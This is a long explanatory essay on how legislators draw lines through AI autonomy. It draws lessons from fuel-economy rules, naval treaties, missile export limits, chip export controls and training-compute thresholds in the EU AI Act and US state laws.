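# How the law defines autonomous AI when autonomy is a matter of degree

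## What autonomy is, and why the law needs a line through it

In artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. It ranges from a program that answers a question and stops to a system that works for days and reports when it has finished. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. Governments have begun to write laws for such systems, and older laws on weapons and personal data already depend on how involved a person is in what a machine does. Each of these laws contains a scope definition, the clause that sets out which systems or acts the law covers.

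Autonomy comes in degrees, but a definition of a law's scope must either include a system or exclude it. Drafters have handled this in several ways. Some set numerical limits. Others ask what a system's makers designed it for, which tasks it performs without human intervention, or whether a person took a real part in the decision. Still others define the whole field broadly and sort it afterwards, or divide it into numbered levels.

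### One model, three set-ups

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company uses a language model to help pay supplier invoices. In the simplest arrangement, the model is a chatbot. The bookkeeper pastes in an invoice, asks whether it matches the order, and then makes the payment themselves. The company could instead connect the same model to its email and bank account and have it prepare each payment, which goes out only after the bookkeeper approves it. Or the company could remove the approval step, so that the model pays the invoices overnight and leaves a list of what it has paid.

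The model's autonomy varies, but its capability, meaning what it can do whether or not anyone allows it to do so unsupervised, is the same throughout. Automation is different from both and means handing a task over to a machine. The company's standing order for the rent fully automates a payment, and nobody approves it each month, but a person set the payee, amount and date in advance, so the bank's computer has nothing left to decide.

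Drafters often confuse capability with autonomy. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found this confusion repeatedly. Their clearest example is the G7's guiding principles, which single out "the most advanced foundation models". They point out that a very advanced model that only produces text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal.

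Osmond and Jego also deny that autonomy is a matter of degree. They say a system becomes an agent when it stops giving one answer per request and starts working in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out, observing the result and choosing again. That difference is structural, and they think phrases such as "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU's AI Act fail to capture it. The loop does distinguish the chatbot from the overnight agent. But the assistant that waits for a click can run on the same loop as the agent that doesn't wait, and the click surely matters more for a law about payments. Their own proposed definition also relies on degree, since it requires "minimal human intervention" once someone has set the objectives.

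### Why two systems may have no clear order

There is no agreed definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) sort existing research along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They also compare OpenAI's definition, which covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which covers systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at three points and then files an expense claim might well meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI as of March 2026.

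Autonomy is only one of those five dimensions, and it has several parts of its own: how often a person approves what the system does, how long the system runs, which tools and permissions it has, and whether anyone can undo its acts. These parts can vary independently. For example, one research agent might read public web pages unwatched for three days and write a report, while a payment agent might run for only two minutes but be able to send €50,000 irreversibly. Neither is clearly more autonomous, because running time and irreversibility have no common unit.

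Legal philosophers have noticed the same problem with ordinary words. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, quote an example from Timothy Endicott's work on vagueness. A thousand people are scattered about Hyde Park, and a tight group of six angry people is shouting outside a government building. Both are borderline crowds. If a seventh person joins the six, that group becomes more of a crowd than it was, but not more of a crowd than the thousand. Similarly, the payment agent becomes more autonomous if its owner lets it run for three minutes instead of two, but it is still no clearer whether it is more autonomous than the research agent.

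This is a partial order. One system is clearly more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Ranking any other pair requires weighting the dimensions, and the result depends on the weights. Someone who gives running time a heavy weight will rank the research agent first, while someone who gives irreversibility a heavy weight will rank the payment agent first. Any published scale of agent autonomy with numbered levels includes a choice of weights, whether or not its makers state it.

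### Why the answer still has to be yes or no

Legal consequences depend on whether the law covers a system or not. A company has to know before launch whether it must register its product, test it, keep logs or withhold it from sale, and a regulator has to know whether it has any power to investigate. In *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law* (2024), Fennell compares sorting of this kind with the thresholding that turns a greyscale image into black and white, and considers it characteristic of much of law. Levmore (2019) argues in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law* that binary rules are practical because they simplify the instructions to people who must make everyday decisions under legal threat and make work easier for the officials who judge them.

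A drafter can state the line as a rule or as a standard. "No agent may run for more than 24 hours without a person's approval" is a rule, and "no agent may run without adequate supervision" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule is therefore harder to write, because someone must work out in advance where the line should run, and a standard is harder to use, because everyone subject to it has to predict what a judge will say. Rules tend to work better where the same conduct occurs very often, and standards where cases are rare and unlike one another. Either can be simple or detailed, and Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, stresses that the level of detail is a separate question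 from the choice between them.

Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, illustrates the trade-off with driving speed in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). A limit of sixty miles per hour prohibits driving at sixty-five on an empty road in good weather but permits fifty-nine on ice in heavy traffic. A ban on driving at an "unsafe speed" avoids both problems, but it is harder to apply and gives the police more discretion. The 24-hour rule for agents would have the same flaw as the speed limit, because it would cover the research agent but not the payment agent.

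Neither form removes the vagueness of autonomy. Someone who checks an agent every minute is supervising it, and someone who checks once a year is not, but no single extra second between checks seems to end supervision. A rule can set a number, but the number will look arbitrary unless it serves a purpose. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a judge who must say where "tall" begins without knowing whether the point is to reach a closet shelf or to play professional basketball. Where to draw the line for autonomy also depends on the law's purpose. A legislature worried about lost money should draw it at irreversible payments, while one worried about unexplained refusals of credit should draw it somewhere else.

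### Duties that rise gradually

If every place to draw the line is partly arbitrary, one remedy is to make less depend on where it falls. Kolber distinguished in 2014 between smooth and bumpy laws. Under a smooth law, a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. Under a bumpy law, the same change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

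Kolber gives the example of the extra punishment that some American states impose for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. In Arkansas it can reach ten years, but at 1,001 feet there is none. Kolber suggests adding one day in prison for each foot inside the boundary, which comes to almost three years at the school gate and almost nothing at the edge. Both rules and standards can be smooth or bumpy. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother, but either could be used with a rule such as "sixty miles per hour" or a standard such as "unsafe speed".

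The argument for smooth laws is that they make a legislature's mistakes less harmful. If a legislature puts a bumpy line slightly in the wrong place, everyone between that line and the right one suffers the full effect of the mistake, whereas under a smooth law the effect on them is small. Kolber writes about punishment, but the same design would apply fairly easily to AI agents. Required insurance could rise with the sum an agent may spend without approval, and audits could become more frequent as the time between human checks grows.

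Kolber concedes that smooth laws have four drawbacks. Deciding where conduct falls on a scale takes more work than deciding whether it crossed a line. Perfect smoothness is sometimes impossible, since the step from no nights in prison to one is far larger than the step from 999 to 1,000. Fixed penalties may give clearer notice, and they limit the discretion through which bias enters. For AI agents, the work of measurement is likely to be the biggest drawback, because somebody has to keep and check the records that show where each system falls. Smoothing also can't remove every threshold. The speeding fine of $10 per mile still has to start at some speed, and a graduated duty to insure would have to start at some level of autonomy.

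Katz and Sandroni make the more basic objection that cases in the middle generally have no order, so a court can't say that one lies sixty percent of the way along and should get sixty percent of the treatment. Their model is a hiring committee with a hundred candidates, which is unanimous for three, unanimous against ninety and divided over seven. The committee can easily defend hiring three or ten. Hiring any number in between requires ranking the disputed seven, and different reasonable methods of combining the members' views produce different rankings. On this view, courts treat things as either in or out because they have no better option. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, is more sympathetic to smoothness as an ideal but finds that the choice of what to count as an input is open to dispute.

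The objection seems right about a duty that rises with "autonomy" as such, for the reason shown by the examples of the research agent and the payment agent. It is much weaker against a duty tied to one measurable quantity, such as the largest sum an agent may spend without approval, because sums of money can be ordered. But that quantity is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the property the law is about, and people can change it without changing the property.

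### Evasion, overreach and revision

Suppose a statute covers "any system that makes payments without a person approving each one". The bookkeeper's company could add an "approve all" button, have someone press it every morning without reading the list, and claim that the law doesn't apply. This is evasion, which means changing or describing a system so that it falls outside a definition while the risk stays. The statute would also cover the standing order for the rent. This is overreach, which means that a definition covers systems that do not pose the risk the law was written for. If the regulator then announced that pressing one button for forty payments does not count as approval, that would be a revision, a later change to what the definition covers. Revision can come by amendment, official guidance, court ruling or reinterpretation.

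Economists have measured how strongly firms respond to a legal line. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014), Ito and Sallee studied Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set lower targets for heavier cars, in steps. Each step is a threshold, a point on a measured scale at which legal duties change. Under the older of the two schedules they examined, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms. Manufacturers had to meet the targets on average across the cars they sold, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a threshold could make compliance much easier.

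Ito and Sallee had data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. They sorted these by weight into 10-kilogram bins, fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the steps, and adjusted the curve so that the total number of cars stayed the same. The curve estimates how many models there would have been at each weight if the steps had had no effect. The real number was 3.75 times the estimate at 1,520 kilograms and about 8.5 times at 2,020 kilograms. When the government's new schedule of 2009 put the steps at different weights, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps, which makes it hard to believe that manufacturers simply liked the old weights.

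About 10 percent of vehicles had gained weight in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. Ito and Sallee consider their method conservative because it assumes that no car climbed more than one step. The added weight worked against the purpose of the standard, since heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to everyone outside them. A rough calculation put the cost of that added danger alone at around $1 billion a year.

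A subsidy introduced in 2009 rewarded individual models that met the new targets. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified by 2012 had become both more fuel-efficient and heavier. For kei-cars, a Japanese class of very small vehicles, the targets hardly varied with weight, so adding weight gave almost no advantage. Most of the kei-cars that qualified had become slightly lighter.

Weight-based targets still have some value. According to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a University of Chicago summary of the final article, they cost less than a flat standard alone, but twice as much as a flat standard with tradable credits. Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would not have solved the problem, because Ito and Sallee's theory predicts distortion wherever the target depends on weight. The extra kilograms would only have spread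 out along the scale.

Adding 110 kilograms to a car takes engineering, but changing how often an AI agent asks for approval may take one setting, so evasion ought to be easier with AI agents. Any scope definition can therefore be checked by asking what it tests, who applies the test, and what the easiest change is that would alter the result. For the Japanese cars, the test measured weight, the government applied it, and the easiest change was adding weight. For the imagined statute on payments, the test is whether a person approves each one. The company applies it first, when it decides whether the statute covers its system, and the easiest change is the "approve all" button.

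## Numerical limits in arms treaties: warships and missiles

Governments put numerical limits on weapons decades before anyone proposed one for AI. To write such a limit, drafters choose a proxy for the danger, define how to measure it, fix a value, and attach a consequence to exceeding it. Recent rules on AI chips and on the computing used to train models follow the same steps, but limits on warships and missiles have a much longer record.

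### The Washington treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race in battleships. Their main proxy for a ship's fighting power was displacement, the weight of water the ship pushes aside, which equals its own weight. A heavier ship can carry larger guns, thicker armour and more powerful engines.

The official British text, the Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limits capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers, to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. Aircraft carriers have separate limits, and any other warship may weigh at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of at most 8 inches. The parties also capped the total tonnage of their capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000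 each for France and Italy. They did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, the fast, medium-sized warships that came under the 10,000-ton limit.

A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the treaty also had to define tonnage. "Standard displacement" meant the weight of the ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with its ammunition, food and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes this as a compromise. An American ship built to cross the Pacific needed far more fuel than an Italian one built for the Mediterranean, and if fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. The blog adds that no ship was ever in this condition. The American cruiser *Pensacola* had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and weighed 11,512 tons fully loaded.

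### What the navies built

The treaty largely stopped the building of battleships, and navies competed in cruisers instead. The drafters meant 10,000 tons as a maximum, but it soon became the normal size. By 1930 the United States was planning fifteen cruisers with 8-inch guns and a combined weight of 150,000 tons, an average of exactly 10,000. The *Pensacola* came out 900 tons under the limit, but few navies wanted to leave permitted tonnage unused. Ito and Sallee found the same clustering at the weight steps for Japanese cars.

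None of this broke the treaty. The first way a numerical limit can fail is that every party measures honestly and complies, but still builds weapons as dangerous as the limit allows.

Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below the treaty's size threshold for carriers. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft, so a smaller ship did not count toward Japan's carrier allowance of 81,000 tons. Japan laid down the *Ryūjō* in November 1929 with a planned displacement of about 8,000 metric tons. During construction the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard to 48, which required a second hangar on top of a lightly built hull. This made the ship top-heavy, and by 1936 alterations had raised its standard displacement to about 10,600 metric tons, above the treaty threshold.

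### What the London treaty closed and opened

The same five powers signed a second treaty in London in April 1930, while the *Ryūjō* was still under construction. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefines a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so the *Ryūjō* now counted as one. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted ceilings on their total cruiser tonnage. The Washington treaty had required navies to report the displacement of new capital ships and carriers only. The London treaty extended this to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with reports due within a month of starting each vessel and again within a month of finishing it.

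The new text also created gaps. It exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less altogether, and Japan soon built torpedo boats that were under 600 tons on paper but carried so much armament that one capsized in 1934. A cruiser could have a flight deck without counting as a carrier. The cruiser ceilings did not bind France or Italy.

The most important loophole came from a new division of cruisers into heavy and light, based on whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches in calibre. The treaty capped the total tonnage of both types, but it limited the number of ships only for heavy cruisers, allowing eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. A navy could therefore build a cruiser as big as the heavy ones, fit it with many guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and count it as light.

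Japan already had its twelve heavy cruisers, so it built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship. It reported the standard displacement as 8,500 tons. The true figure was about 11,000 tons, 29 percent more than declared and above the 10,000 tons that the Washington treaty allowed any cruiser. Across the four ships, the difference came to about 10,000 tons, as much as an extra cruiser. From 1939 the navy replaced each ship's fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns, a change the designers had provided for from the start. Both treaties had expired at the end of 1936, so the change broke no rule.

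Understating the tonnage did break a rule, and it is a different failure from building to the limit. Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit, but other ships also exceeded it. Japan's earlier *Myōkō* class came to about 11,600 tons against a limit of 10,000. An overweight ship doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat, because designers can underestimate weights, but a navy that knows the finished ship's weight and reports a lower figure doesn't have that excuse. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Each government declared its own numbers, and a rival could estimate the weight only from the declared length, width and depth in the water.

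### A payload and a range

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty, that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. Its 35 partners now apply common export guidelines through their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The strictest guidelines cover Category I, which includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partners should have "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only rarely. Governments judge exports of less sensitive items, which fall under Category II, case by case.

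Both figures came from a Pentagon working group in June 1983. Tom Karako, who directs a missile defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprints an account of the meeting in the center's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025). A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear weapon a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to spread. A commander there would want to keep launchers well behind the front and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres. Both figures therefore had a rationale, but it was specific to one kind of warhead and to Korea's geography.

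Range and payload also depend on each other. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres might well fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, which would put it in Category I. The MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* therefore tells officials to consider how far a system could go if its user reduced the payload to gain range, and warns that the answer may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications. A seller therefore can't avoid the limit just by changing the advertised figures, but a manufacturer can still design a missile to fall just short of it. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile at 280 kilometres and 480 kilograms.

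### Drones under a rule for missiles

The MTCR lists target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles, so a large drone meets the Category I test if it can carry enough weight far enough. The American Reaper and Global Hawk both meet it. An F-16 fighter could easily do so too, but the regime excludes manned aircraft. Coverage of such aircraft therefore depends on whether the pilot sits in the aircraft or at a ground station, regardless of how much the pilot decides.

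From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the rule for slower drones. Two years of talks produced no agreement, according to *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in Category II. The Reaper and Global Hawk are well below that limit, and the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at nearly 900, is above it.

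*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports arguments for and against the decision. R. Clarke Cooper of the State Department pointed to growing civilian and military demand for drones and to China's exports of them. The White House complained that outdated standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, replied that the decision undermined a global regime and would let others ignore its limits. She also doubted that it would win sales, because the market was moving to smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Senator Bob Menendez feared that more of the deadliest American weapons would reach governments that abuse human rights.

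Speed separates a Reaper from a Tomahawk, but the regime exists to stop the delivery of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which slow aircraft can also deliver. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the speed test would affect the spread of such weapons. It also noted that RAND Corporation studies from 2014 and 2018 had played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could legitimise a later one for missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use such missiles in ordinary operations too.

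In September 2025 the second Trump administration stopped comparing drones with missiles. The State Department said it would review requests for drones case by case, much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this would make it possible to sell Saudi Arabia the more than 100 Reaper drones it had requested.

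Supporters think the new comparison is more accurate. In a CSIS panel discussion, *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako called the 2020 change a "halfway house" and said that drones are aircraft. He added that the rules for fighters still include conditions on human rights and on protecting the technology. In his paper, he argues that American refusals only created other suppliers, and that Chinese drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes. As evidence, he notes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones in February 2022, not American ones, which he attributes to the MTCR.

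The Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of the same size. Stohl made this point in 2020. The argument about lost sales is stronger for large drones such as the Reaper.

The objections to the 2025 change are mostly the same as those to the 2020 change, but they are stronger because the United States no longer uses even a speed limit to separate the drones it presumptively refuses to export from the rest. The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the decision but noted that it was not yet clear which drones the government would find acceptable to export, and to whom. Case-by-case review is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so the buyer learns what it requires only when the government decides on the request.

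Neither change altered the MTCR's guidelines. Shipbuilders worked around the warship limit, whereas a government applying the drone test to its own exports changed the consequence of failing it. The figures remain in use. *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), a rule on civil drones from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, relaxed licensing for some long-range cargo and crop-spraying models sold to close partners, but only if they cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

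### When the number stops tracking the danger

Drones show a third failure, in which the proxy stops tracking the danger even if nobody cheats or builds up to the limit. In the 1980s a missile without precise guidance needed a large warhead to make up for its inaccuracy, so payload was a fair sign of what it could do. Karako argues that precise guidance has ended this. The Shahed drones that Iran supplied to Russia carry a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, a tenth of the 500-kilogram Category I figure, and Russia has used them to hit Ukrainian power stations hundreds of kilometres away. Meanwhile, the limit covered the Global Hawk, which carries cameras and radar. The payload test thus became both too narrow and too broad for conventional attack, though 500 kilograms may still be about right for a first-generation nuclear warhead.

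Each failure needs a different remedy. Inspectors would have found the undeclared tonnage in the *Mogami* class, but they could have done nothing about the *Ryūjō* as first designed, because its declared weight was true and the fault lay in the definition. A stricter limit doesn't help once the proxy no longer tracks the danger. Lowering the payload limit to 50 kilograms would have covered the Shahed, but also a great many harmless aircraft. Drafters then have to measure something else, and export officials have tried flight time. The American rule of 2026 eases exports of commercial drones that can stay up for less than an hour. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that China revised its own thresholds in October 2026, tightening some and easing others for products now in wide civilian use.

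### What the limits achieved

Numerical limits are still useful because they can be checked, even if imperfectly. Anyone can identify the *Mogami* class as a violation by comparing its 11,000 tons with the treaty's limit. If the treaty had banned "excessively powerful cruisers" instead, Japan could have argued that its ships did not fit that description.

The naval limits also held back a lot of shipbuilding. The Washington treaty's tables list 28 American capital ships to be scrapped at the outset. Thirteen of them were unfinished. Two of those became aircraft carriers, and the navy sank another, the battleship *Washington*, as a target in 1924. With a few listed exceptions, no party could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, and the London treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936. The treaty wasn't the only reason for the restraint, since the governments that signed it wanted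 to save money anyway. But later events suggest that the numerical limit mattered. A successor treaty of 1936 (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) kept the limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to join, and in 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

Some of the best testimony for the missile limits comes from Karako, a critic who wants the presumption of denial dropped for close allies. In his CSIS paper, he credits the presumption with doing "tremendous good" against programmes to build missiles like the Soviet Scud in countries including Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. He says it worked because the United States and its allies led the world in the technology at the time and could agree on which buyers to refuse. In the panel discussion, he added that the regime's limits were the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep under its 2004 disarmament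 agreement.

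## Numerical limits on computing: chips, training runs and task length

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales of supercomputers, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. By the 1990s American officials were rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating was a proxy that anyone could calculate from a computer's specification. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher figure indicates greater raw speed, but not how well a machine will perform a particular task.

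### A limit that ordinary computers overtook

In 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and for China, Russia, India and Pakistan it was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for everyone else. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the later increases for these countries, to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

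The government raised the limit as faster computers came onto the market. Intel's new Itanium chip reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips came to 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO found that the official justification focused on how widely available such computers were. GAO had complained before that the government never worked out which military uses it wanted to prevent. That matters because weapons designers don't need more computing power when computers get cheaper. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. A machine of that speed was just as useful for the purpose in 2002, but by then governments could no longer control who had one.

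In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries, and requiring officials to check on it after delivery. The law also made the figure harder to change, because the president could raise it only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months, a period Congress later cut to 60 days. By January 2002 officials were about 700 inspections behind, and some of the computers awaiting inspection were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

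Buyers could also link many permitted computers into a cluster. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. This measure counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. A machine capable of two trillion such operations per second scores 1.8 if it is a vector machine and 0.6 if it is a cluster of ordinary processors. The new limit was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence.

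In 2006, the bureau left out operations on shorter numbers because counting them overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. But neural networks train well on 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers, and AI chips get most of their speed from such operations, so the government had to count them when it set limits for AI chips in 2022.

### Chips made to fit

The chip rule of October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was an interconnect rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because a large model trains on thousands of chips that constantly share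 their results. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia then sold China the A800, an A100 with the same processing power and an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. The H800 scored about 15,800 on processing, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its interconnect was too slow for the rule to apply. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

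By October 2023 the government had learned that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect limit, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and this covered the A800 and H800. It also introduced performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from ordering a larger number of smaller chips instead.

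Suppose a manufacturer splits an 800-square-millimetre design with a score of 6,400 into four chips of 200 square millimetres. The rule covers any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Each smaller chip scores only 1,600 but has a density of 8, so each is covered. To get under the density limit, the manufacturer would have to spread the same processing over more silicon, which costs more. A second, lighter tier covers less powerful chips, starting at a score of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, or 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

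Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below the limits in both parts of the lower tier. It was poor for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a lot when a trained model is generating text. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in July the government said it would grant one. The 2023 rule was also too broad. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if they scored below 4,800, so it covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia released a version for China that scored about 4,700.

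### The chip limits in late 2026

In January 2026 the government kept these limits but relaxed the consequences of exceeding them, as it had done with the missile limits for drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to include chips already on sale.

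The conditions cap sales to China at half the volume of the same chip sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, a check that the naval treaties lacked. The bureau still decides whether to approve a sale. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

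A limit on shipping chips does not stop a company from renting them over the internet. The 2023 rule already required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in many other countries, but a Chinese company could still rent time in somebody else's data centre. Hogan Lovells confirms in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the licence requirement survived when the government stopped enforcing a broader rule in May 2025.

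A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. EconoTimes, in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in those countries will pass chips on. The government now counts the total computing power a customer can use, which is closer to its concern than the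 speed of one chip.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Laws on AI models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, as a proxy for capability. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall quite regularly as training compute rises, provided the developer uses the extra computation sensibly.

The total number of operations in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

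Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and this model's training used almost four times that. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, falls below the threshold at about 6.3 × 10^24. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to make that case itself.

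California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Llama 3.1 is well below it. Any developer that trains a model above that threshold must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Only a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

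New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 identified large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on computing for their most advanced models, but a later agreement with the governor replaced that test with California's. Spending on training is at least related to how powerful a model is, whereas revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore train a very dangerous model and avoid the heavier duties.

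### What training compute leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, but V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability.

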